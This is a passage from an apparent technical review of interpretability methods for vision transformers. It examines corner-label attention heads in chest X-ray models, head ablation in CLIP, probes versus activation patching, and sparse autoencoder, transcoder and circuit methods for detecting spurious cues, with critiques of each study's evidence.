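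In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives this as a reason why single neurons often respond strongly to concepts that people see as unrelated. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one neuron that responds to people and to brackets, and another that responds to donuts and carrots. It also notes that the number of concepts a neuron responds to depends on the observer, since "airplane" and "airport" can count as two concepts or as one called "aviation". *VisionLogic* (2025) found that, in both a ResNet and a vision transformer, one unit can cover several concepts and several units can cover the same one.

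Sparse autoencoders are one answer to this, and studying connections is another. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for single parts show which information a network encodes but not how it travels. If a polysemantic neuron feeds two later parts, a researcher can cut one connection and keep the other. Their method doesn't separate individual neurons, though, because it treats each MLP as one unit.

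Several parts of the model can also perform the same function. If either of two heads is enough to pass on a watermark, ablating one of them leaves the logit unchanged, just as removing one of two watermarks did in the pixel example. When an ablation has no effect, the head may therefore play no role, or another part may make up for its loss.

### A head that attends to the corner of chest X-rays

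Muhumuza and Kalenzi encountered this ambiguity in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026). They ran 200 chest X-rays, many stamped with patient identifiers or hospital labels, through a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. For each of the 144 heads, they measured how the class token's attention was spread over the patches.

On the first X-ray examined, which had a text label in the top left corner, head 10 of layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%, and the most any other head gave to one patch was 12.4%.

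To check the other images, the researchers divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to the 36 central patches, which roughly cover the lungs. They called an image "spurious" if this ratio was above 2, as it was for 123 images (62%). The mean ratio was 57.5 in these images and 0.77 in the other 77.

The highly significant difference between the two groups was guaranteed, because the researchers sorted the images by the ratio and then tested whether the groups differed in that same ratio. In the 123 images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average (1.64% each), compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly. This is a clear preference, but far below the 34.6% in the first example. The ratios are probably large because the head gives the lungs almost no attention.

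The researchers also did not report checking by eye which X-rays had a label in that corner. They inferred the labels from the corner's local contrast, which was higher in the 123 images. Edge density did not differ between the groups (p = 0.622), though text should increase it. This evidence fits "corner-contrast detector", one of the paper's names for the head, better than "annotation-reader", especially as the model had not been trained on X-rays.

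Muhumuza and Kalenzi next covered the corner with flat grey. This raised attention to the lungs nearly eightfold, but it also raised attention to the corner, since a grey square stands out on an X-ray. They then filled the corner with realistic tissue texture instead. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images, while attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the "spurious" images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99).

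This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. The evidence is less specific to labels than the researchers suggest. Corner attention fell in 158 images, but the head had strongly favored the corner in only 123, so at least 35 of the drops were in images where it had not.

The same head also favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection. On the original 200, one head in DeiT-Base favoured it in 88% of images and one in ViT-Large/16 in 80%. The preference persisted after the researchers fine-tuned all 12 layers of ViT-B/16 on X-rays. Of the 123 images, 121 still met the criterion, although the training set had only 200 images.

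Then they removed the head from two classifiers that other people had fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Classifier and heads removed | "Spurious" images | Other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses, head 10 of layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia or not, head 10 of layer 8 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five diagnoses, three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

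Removing heads changed some predictions, but no more often in images where the removed head favoured the corner. The counts are small, with six predictions changed in one group and four in the other in the top row, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Redundant encoding, or a label the classifier hardly uses

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the label redundantly, with many parts carrying the same information and the rest compensating when some are removed. If so, a classifier could depend heavily on the label without any small ablation revealing it, and the problem would appear only when the hospital moved the model to a clinic with different labels. This is plausible because pneumonia detectors have relied on a hospital's metal token before.

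Alternatively, the classifiers may hardly use the label. The head may attend to the corner without affecting the diagnosis, since attention weights don't show what a token contains or what later layers do with it.

Removing three heads does not rule out this rival explanation. The researchers argue that it does because the label's signal is "demonstrably present", but they demonstrated only an effect on attention. If a classifier ignored the label, removing heads would disturb both groups of images about equally, which is what happened.

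The three-head test is also weak evidence about redundancy, because the two additional heads were chosen for how concentrated their attention was, regardless of whether it went to the corner. Both attend mostly to nearby patches and never give more than about 9% of their attention to any one patch. The researchers also measured attention in one model but ablated heads in two others. The head probably behaves similarly in those classifiers, since it survived the researchers' own fine-tuning, but they don't report measuring this.

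Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had X-rays with the corner painted out, but they did not record the fine-tuned classifiers' diagnosis scores on them. If painting out the label changes the output more than painting out an equally large area elsewhere, the classifier relies on the label and the failed ablations suggest redundancy. If it doesn't, the classifier relies too little on the label for an ablation to reveal much.

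*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for models that take images and text:

$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong after misleading edit}] - \Pr[\text{wrong after control edit}]$$

For X-rays, the misleading edit could replace the label with one from a hospital where the disease is much rarer or more common, and the control could replace it with another label from the same hospital. If the classifier were wrong in 14% of cases after the misleading edit and 5% after the control, $R$ would be 9 percentage points. Conflicting labels matter because a classifier that can use either the lungs or the label may not change its answer when the label is only removed.

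A further run would test redundancy directly by painting out the label after removing the three heads. Suppose this lowers the "pneumonia" logit by 0.9, compared with 1.0 in the intact classifier. The three heads would then account for about a tenth of the label's effect, and other parts of the model for the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose fine-tuning one model on X-rays with labels and another on the same X-rays without them, which would take more resources.

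### Information that is present but unused

The current evidence on the corner head shows at most that the network encodes something about the label. Similarly, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that a model may encode patient characteristics such as race or sex, and that it remains unclear how to establish whether it uses them. Achara and colleagues cite clinical tests in which models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

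Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a property by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read that property from the model's internal state. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared such probes with activation patching (also used by Wang and Lu), which copies tokens between two runs. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on an empty grid, until it made no errors.

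The researchers ran the model on one picture with objects A and B and another with only A. In the middle layers, they copied A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although A looks the same in both pictures. By that depth, A's token must have contained some information about B, much as a bird's token picks up information about the lake. Yet probes on the object tokens in these layers recovered the count poorly.

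The final layers showed the reverse. Probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the class token also passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before copying that token had any effect on the answer.

| Token | Depth | Probe reads the count | Copying changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
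| Object | Final layers | Over 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle layers | Over 90% | No |
| Class token | Final layers | Over 90% | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that later attention layers keep adding information from the patches to the class token, which would outweigh a change made too early. They call this explanation preliminary.

Part of the result follows from the architecture, since the classifier reads only the class token and the object tokens can't affect the prediction after the last attention layer. The probes may also have done poorly partly because they had only 750 training images, while each token has 768 numbers. The model as a whole does rely on the count. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can't locate the tokens that matter at a given depth, which is a narrower finding than that a model ignores a cue it encodes.

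A direction in a model's internal state can also have a strong effect on behaviour but distinguish tasks poorly. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the direction with the strongest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's behaviour distinguished two kinds of task with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions, so accuracy alone can't identify which direction the model uses, if any.

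Probes can also predict a spurious cue that the model does not represent, because the cue correlates with something the model does represent. If a model's internal state contained only the type of bird, a probe could still predict the background on the Waterbirds training set with 95% accuracy by answering "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) criticises concept tests based on decoding for flagging concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other.

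### Removing CLIP's location heads

Removing attention heads has reduced CLIP's reliance on image backgrounds. Before removing any, Gandelsman and colleagues worked out what each head in the last four layers does. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 short image descriptions and picks the one that explains the most variation in a head's output across images. It then subtracts that description's direction from the output and repeats the search.

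Some heads in ViT-L/14 had a clear theme. One head's top descriptions were of shapes: a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Another's were of photographs from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads were as mixed as polysemantic neurons, including one whose list contained dogs, a bridge and the letter R.

The researchers then replaced the direct contribution of each head they had labelled a location head with its average, and tested CLIP on Waterbirds without further training. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

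| CLIP model | Worst group, intact | Location heads removed | Best random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

For ViT-L/14, removing the selected heads produced a gain of 25 points, compared with 10 for the best random set. The model also depended less on the background. It recognised about 95% of landbirds on land both before and after the removal, while the share it recognised on water rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The gap due to the background therefore shrank by about half, from 47 to 22 points. For ViT-B/16, removing random heads could produce more than half of the gain.

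An improvement after ablating a head doesn't by itself show that the head passed on a spurious cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed CLIP's heads one at a time and found that removing just one could improve image retrieval by up to 1.2%, even though the task had no planted cue.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extended the approach to other transformers. In DeiT, removing selected components raised accuracy from 73.3% to 81.5% for waterbirds on land and from 78.7% to 88.6% for landbirds on water, but lowered it by one or two points in the other groups. CLIP gained more than 20 points in both difficult groups but lost about 10 in each of the easy ones. DINOv2's accuracy hardly changed, as it was already above 96% in every group.

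TextSpan requires a person to read the descriptions and decide which heads to remove. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Debiasing CLIP*. Using pictures whose background doesn't match the bird, they compared the heads that mattered most when CLIP was wrong with those that mattered most when it was right. Removing the heads linked to errors raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy only from 44.5% to 51.8%. In the same tests, removing the TextSpan heads raised it to 61.8%, still well below the 72.9% in the original study. Yeo and colleagues reached 74.6% by also amplifying the contributions of heads associated with the correct class, so most of their gain came from adding this second step.

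When the researchers asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, the set of heads that mattered most was different from the set linked to errors. Removing this new set severely damaged CLIP's ability to name the background, while removing the heads linked to errors did much less harm. The researchers conclude that some heads encode the background and others associate it with a type of bird. If so, an auditor who searches for heads that respond to water may remove the wrong ones. For gender and occupation, however, the two sets were identical.

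Removing heads that encode the background can also discard useful information. The CounterAnimal photographs cover 45 ImageNet classes, but CLIP had to choose among all 1,000. Removing the TextSpan heads reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy on the difficult photographs from 66.1% to 62.5% and widened the accuracy gap between the easy and difficult photographs.

Written text offers the closest comparison with the X-ray study. People can fool CLIP by sticking a misleading word on an object. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this to attention heads that add information about the text to the class token, and set their output there to zero as a defence. Researchers knew that the word affected CLIP's answer before they looked for the heads. However, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found that such heads respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real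 words, so suppressing them also reduces CLIP's ability to read the text in a scene.

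## Finding spurious cues as concepts inside the model

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head carries, including information unrelated to the suspected cue. Concept methods try to separate this information by finding directions or sparse features in the model's internal state that each represent one property a person can name, such as "water", regardless of which neurons and heads produce it.

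### What earlier methods need in advance

The concept scores in the study by Adebayo and colleagues are based on concept activation vectors, which require the auditor to name a concept and supply example pictures of it. If most of the pictures of water also show blue sky, the vector for "water" may partly represent the color blue. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the linear classifiers behind these vectors are often very accurate while relying heavily on spurious cues, features that merely correlate with the concept.

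Clustering heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, doesn't require a name for the cue, but the cue has to produce a recurring pattern in the maps, as a source tag in the lower left corner does and a colour tint doesn't. Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, doesn't depend on a fixed location, but it needs a channel that responds to the cue and little else. Such a channel is hard to find in a vision transformer, because its neurons tend to be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks.

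*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that needs class labels but no labels for the cue. It splits the model's internal state into concepts and calculates how a small step towards the correct answer would change each one. If a model relies on water to recognise waterbirds, correcting its error on a waterbird it missed on land tends to raise the "water" concept, while correcting its error on a landbird it called a waterbird on a lake tends to lower it. Concepts that belong to the bird itself differ much less between the two corrections. The method improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in Waterbirds and in a set of celebrity portraits. However, it learns from the model's mistakes, and few of these may be informative if the held-out images contain no exceptions to the correlation.

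### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds its own list of features. Researchers run the model on many images, save the token vectors at one layer, and train a small network to rewrite each vector $x$ using a few entries from a large dictionary. In a common version, called TopK,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

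The encoder subtracts a learned vector $b$ and multiplies the result by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which gives one number per dictionary feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Other versions don't fix the number of active features and add a penalty instead, for example

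$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the network use fewer or weaker features.

In the earlier two-neuron example, $n_1$ responds to birds and water, and $n_2$ to tags and water. A dictionary could give "bird" the direction $(1, 0)$, "tag" the direction $(0, 1)$ and "water" the direction $(1, 1)$. A bird on water produces the vector $(2, 1)$, which the autoencoder can write as "bird" plus "water". Setting "water" to zero leaves $(1, 0)$. Model A's logit, $n_1 - n_2$, stays at 1, while model B's, $n_1 + n_2$, falls from 3 to 1. This matches the effect of removing the water from the picture, whereas ablating $n_1$ did not.

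The same dictionary can also describe an image incorrectly. A bird with a tag and no water produces $(1, 1)$. The feature "water" alone reconstructs this vector exactly, whereas the true description needs two features, so the preference for sparsity favours the wrong description.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE always loses some of the vector it reconstructs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained SAEs on three vision transformers and accepted an SAE if it left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. A small spurious cue could be in that unexplained part.

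Explained variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the prediction. Suppose the vector varies independently along two directions, $u$ and $v$, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the logit is $0.1u + 5v$. A dictionary that omits $v$ explains 99% of the variance in the vector but only 4% of the variance in the logit.

Gohil, Sheng and Feng found such a mismatch in *ViSAEBench*, which trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images, using five ViT-B models with different pre-training. Reconstruction error and performance on later tasks diverged substantially across the five models (rank correlation −0.70), so a low error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept what the model needs.

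The choice of model affected most of their measurements more than the SAE's settings did. None of the SAEs for an MAE model's features had more spatial structure than chance would produce, but the SAEs for the other four models did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that located cues well in CLIP will do so in another transformer.

The training images also limit which cues an SAE can isolate. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to have a separate feature for a particular hospital's label, because such photographs rarely show one. If the auditor runs that SAE on chest X-rays, the label may activate only general features such as "text" or "white rectangle", or may appear only as reconstruction error.

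### Giving a feature a name

The directions in the dictionary are only numbered, so someone has to work out what each one represents, usually by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people annotated 200 features in each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, 6,600 in total. They saw the most active patches and classes as well as the images, which made the features easier to interpret.

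In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features easier to interpret than ordinary neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for concepts such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. Features in early layers could be precise but odd. One responded to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lined up with the patch grid.

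Li and colleagues automated the naming of features in ViSAE, their toolbox for vision transformers. ViSAE uses CLIP's shared space for images and text to match a feature to a term in a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. These range from colours and edges, through textures, shapes and objects, to actions and relations such as "jumping" or "above". The toolbox also includes 64,000 images for training and probing the SAEs.

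Li and colleagues report that their images cover concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet, and that their vocabulary improves naming accuracy by 28.7% over existing concept sets. But an auditor can't work out from an improvement over other vocabularies how often a particular name is right. One of ViSAE's features is named "bark", which could refer to a tree or a dog. Automatic naming also can't use a term outside its vocabulary, and it inherits any confusion in CLIP's representation.

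A feature's name is a hypothesis about what activates it. If a feature called "bird feeder" actually responds to red plastic, an auditor who removes feeders from the test pictures may replace them with something that activates it just as strongly. The auditor can test the name by editing pictures. If the name is right, adding a feeder of another colour should activate the feature, and adding a red plastic bucket should not.

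### Finding the patches behind a feature

Most researchers locate a feature in an image by recording its activation at every patch token and overlaying these values on the image. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an SAE for CLIP that maps each concept this way. Li and colleagues produce similar maps even for "looking at" and "jumping".

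Such a map has an advantage over an ordinary saliency map because it shows one named property. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), a vision transformer correctly classified a blue jay, and Grad-CAM marked the pixels that supposedly mattered. Using an SAE, the researchers found a feature that responded to the jay's wing and to similar patches on other birds, and they named it "blue feathers". When they suppressed it, the model's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue colouring.

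However, Han and colleagues found that the patch where a feature is most active is often not the one that activated it. Finding the source requires a further step, such as changing input patches and measuring the feature's activation, or following gradients from the feature back to the pixels. This step is always necessary for features on the class token.

### How ViSAE traces an effect

A list of active concepts shows what the model encodes. To find out how the concepts affect one another, Li and colleagues set one concept to zero and measure what happens in the next layer. Let $\hat{x}$ be the reconstructed representation at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{x}^{\setminus s}$ the same reconstruction with concept $s$ set to zero. With $a_t$ for the activation of concept $t$ after the next layer, the influence of $s$ on $t$ is

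$$I_{s \to t} = a_t(\hat{x}) - a_t(\hat{x}^{\setminus s}).$$

Suppose that setting "sign" to zero lowers "stop sign" from 5.0 to 1.5 and leaves "bus" at 4.0. The link from "sign" to "stop sign" has a strength of 3.5, and the link from "sign" to "bus" has a strength of zero. Repeating this between layers gives a concept circuit, a graph of concepts and their effects on each other. In the paper's example of a school bus, the early layers contain colours such as "yellow" and "green", later ones contain "vehicle", "lights" and "trees", and the last one shown contains "bus", "stop sign" and "school".

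Both runs in this formula start from the SAE's reconstruction. If the first run started from the original representation instead, the drop would include reconstruction error as well as the effect of the concept.

Zeroing one concept at a time can also miss redundant concepts, just as removing one watermark at a time did. If either "tree" or "forest" alone is enough to support "landbird", the circuit may include no link from either.

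### Sorting 1,900 failures

Li and colleagues also used ViSAE to sort errors. They collected about 1,900 misclassified images from 38 classes and looked for concepts that distinguished wrong predictions from right ones. When the model mistook a canoe for a paddle, these concepts included "holding", "people", "mountain" and "water". When it mistook parallel bars for a high bar, they included "gymnast", "flying" and "downward".

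The researchers distinguished seven kinds of failure. Colour bias was the most common, at 23.7%. Background shortcuts and part–whole confusion each accounted for between 15.8% and 18.4%. Missing key concepts, spurious co-occurrence, misleading motion and age bias together made up the remaining 42% or so.

These percentages match whole numbers of classes (for example, 9 of 38 is 23.7%), so they probably count classes by their main kind of failure. The figures don't show that colour bias caused 23.7% of the 1,900 errors, because a class with 20 errors would count as much as one with 100.

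Not all seven kinds involve a spurious cue, either. A person in a canoe often holds a paddle, so some of those pictures may show both objects and count as errors partly because only one label is allowed. Even for the background shortcuts, a difference in concepts only suggests a possible cause. "Mountain" might be more common in the canoe pictures that the model gets wrong because they were taken from further away, which makes the canoe smaller. If setting "mountain" to zero changed the answer to "canoe", that would be much better evidence that the model relied on the concept.

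### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the contents of one layer. If a feature for water persists from layer 4 to layer 9, six SAEs may each learn their own version, leaving duplicate features in the circuit. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces this repetition by letting a feature from an early layer account for what happens in several later ones (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

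Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) come from research on language models. In April 2026, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* applied them to vision transformers as a substitute for the MLPs. In September, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* used them to search for spurious cues. That paper is by Chen, Li and Peng, three of the four researchers behind ViSAE.

A CLT learns to reproduce the output of each MLP. With $x^\ell$ for the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for its output, it computes

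$$z^\ell = \phi\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The sum means that features from the same layer and all earlier layers help to reproduce $y^\ell$. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}},$$

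where the second term penalises active features. A smaller extra term discourages features from staying inactive on every image.

Chen and colleagues trained CLTs on ImageNet for two CLIP models, a supervised ViT-B/16, and a DINO model. They chose a dictionary of 6,144 features, with about 35 active at once. Using more features, or having more active at once, reproduced the MLPs better but made each feature less specific. The concepts in a circuit therefore depend partly on how the researchers chose these two numbers.

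### Global circuits

The main attraction of a CLT is that its weights already describe how features affect each other, so researchers can read a first version of the circuit without running any images. Let $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ be the direction that feature $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}$ the direction that a later feature $t$ responds to. The raw weight from $s$ to $t$ is

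$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{st}} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

where $L_{st}$ contains the layers between them. If "water" writes to three such layers, and its directions there match the input direction of "waterbird" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the raw weight is 0.8.

Features share the same space, so two that never occur together can have a large raw weight by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by how often both features are active:

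$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \Pr(a_s > 0,\ a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}.$$

If "water" and "waterbird" are active together 5% of the time, a raw weight of 0.8 between them becomes $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. A raw weight of 2.0 between features that are active together 0.1% of the time becomes 0.002. Chen and colleagues call the global circuit input-invariant, but this correction makes it depend on the images used to count the co-activations.

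The formula also has no term for attention. It measures how well the output of one feature matches the input of another, as if both were on the same token. In a real image, attention first has to move information from the lake to the bird or the class token, and the weight from "water" to "waterbird" doesn't show whether any head does this, or which one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CLTs capture attention only indirectly and that the global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

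To check that the weights were meaningful, they took 50 random ImageNet classes and, for each class, set the ten highest-weighted concepts to their average activations. They compared this with removing random concepts, and with removing the ten concepts ranked highest by raw weight or co-activation alone.

| Mean accuracy | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
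| Random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by final weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The drop from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP is large, and the final weights clearly identify more important concepts than either of their components does alone. The evidence for DINO is weaker. Its accuracy was only five points lower with the final weights than with the raw ones, which is less than the six points by which CLIP's accuracy rose when random concepts were removed.

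This test validates the choice of concepts more than the arrows between them, because removing "wheels" from the model removes all of that concept's effects, including any that the circuit doesn't show. The test also doesn't yet show whether the model relies on spurious cues, since a model should lose accuracy when it loses concepts such as "wheels".

### Circuits for a single image

An auditor often wants to explain one wrong answer. For this, Chen and colleagues multiply the activation of a feature by the gradient of a later feature with respect to it:

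$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

The method adds up the links between the same two features over all token positions and keeps only the concepts and links that matter most for the class score. For a school bus, the resulting circuit runs from "blue" and "grid" to "wheels" and "windows", and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

The link score approximates ablation but, like input × gradient on pixels, it can miss an effect that is already saturated. Summing over positions makes the graph readable but discards where the concepts were, so "water" gets one node whether it came from the lake or a reflection on the bird.

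Chen and colleagues measured the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ by replacing everything outside it with average activations:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the class score, $G$ is the full graph, and $\varnothing$ is the graph with every node replaced by its average. If the full graph scores 10, the averaged graph scores 2, and the circuit alone scores 8, the circuit's faithfulness is $(8-2)/(10-2) = 0.75$. On CLIP, the CLT circuits beat SAE circuits of matching size by 24.4% on average.

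Like a faithful saliency map, a faithful circuit has to include any shortcut that the model uses.

### The rule for suspicious concepts

Chen and colleagues propose finding shortcuts by comparing how much the model uses a concept with how often the concept occurs with the class. For each class, they find the late feature that most affects the class score. They then look up the weight from each earlier concept to this feature and count how often the two are active together in pictures of the class.

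A concept is suspect if it has a high weight but seldom occurs with the class. It counts as causal if it has a high weight and occurs often, and as non-discriminative if it occurs often but has a low weight. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the rule picked out "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds.

Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues, which makes the new result credible but limits what it proves. Chen and colleagues don't report how many suspicious concepts the rule finds across the other 998 classes, or how many of them a person would reject. Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 13 hours to inspect all 1,000 classes, so the rule might save little time if it produced thousands of false leads.

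The rule can also fail on the most familiar example of a spurious cue, the water backgrounds in Waterbirds. If the auditor uses the Waterbirds training set as the reference, "water" will be active in nearly every image of the class, and a model that relies heavily on it will get the verdict "causal". The same would happen with any cue common enough to predict the class very well. The rule works better for feeders because most hummingbird pictures don't show one.

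It can also mistake a core feature for a spurious cue. A duck's webbed feet are usually under water, so "webbed feet" may have a high weight and a low co-activation, as the spurious cue "feeder" does.

Chen and colleagues define a spurious concept by how rarely it occurs in an unbiased environment, and they combine pictures from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome to approximate one. This helps if the collections have different biases, but not if they share one, for example because people everywhere photograph aeroplanes against the sky. A set of pictures with deliberately varied backgrounds would be a better reference, but making one requires already suspecting that the background is a spurious cue.

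The rule also conflicts somewhat with the weights, because the final weight already includes a factor for co-activation, which puts rare concepts at a disadvantage. If a feeder is active with the hummingbird feature in 15% of cases and a beak in 90%, the feeder needs six times the beak's raw weight to get the same final weight. Raw weights would avoid this, but they contain the accidental links that the correction was meant to remove.

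*From What to How* (2025) looks for features whose meaning or importance is unexpected, rather than selecting them by frequency. It combines a feature's contribution to CLIP's output with a description of the images that activate it. This could catch a common cue such as water, if the auditor's expectations are right.

With either approach, a person still has to decide which cues are spurious, because that depends on the task. Graffiti is an easy case. A railway track is harder because, although it isn't part of a freight car, freight cars are rarely found without one, and for some purposes those rare cases don't matter.

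### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also builds circuits from concepts, but it takes the concepts from SAEs trained on the residual stream of every layer. These concepts can represent contributions from attention as well as from the MLPs, whereas a CLT learns to reproduce only the MLPs. However, the circuit leaves out the attention heads and MLPs themselves, so it doesn't explain what they did.

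The researchers score the link from feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer by

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If "graffiti" has an activation of 3 and a median of 0, raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5 per unit, and that feature raises the class score by 0.8 per unit, the link scores $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$.

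They begin with the features in the last layer that matter most for the class, then go back one layer at a time and keep the features with the strongest links to those already in the circuit. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

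Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them made a large difference. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuit sizes.

| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
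| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The SAE features were clearly better building blocks than neurons. For CLIP, correcting the gradients alone added 30 points. Chen and colleagues found that CLT circuits are more faithful than SAE circuits, but they describe link scores that use ordinary gradients. Some of that gap might close if both kinds of circuit used corrected gradients.

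The links between the circuit's features are less certain than one would expect from the faithfulness scores. When the researchers ablated the circuit's features in one layer of the supervised ViT, the circuit's later features lost 54.5% of their activation on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The effect is larger than chance, but much of it comes from disturbing the model at all.

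The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues and examined one picture containing the cue for each class. The cue appeared in all seven circuits. For the freight car, "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" in layer 9 led to a "freight car" feature in layer 10. Here too the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who didn't would have to recognize that graffiti was the spurious cue, even though all three concepts could plausibly appear in a picture of a freight car.

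This method keeps the SAE's reconstruction error as a node in the graph, so an auditor who finds a strong error node knows that the list of concepts is incomplete, though not what is missing. For example, in a circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object, an error node was among the contributors, which shows that the model used something the dictionary had left out.

### Circuits made of connections

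In Vi-CD, a method by Żukowska and colleagues (April 2026), a circuit is a set of connections between nodes, each of which is an attention head or a whole MLP. The method uses no dictionaries or names.

They use two versions of each picture, the original $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which an image editor has painted out the object and filled in the gap. If $r_u$ is what part $u$ writes, then a later part $v$ receives

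$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The method removes connections one by one and leaves out those whose removal hardly affects the class score. On a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the target class.

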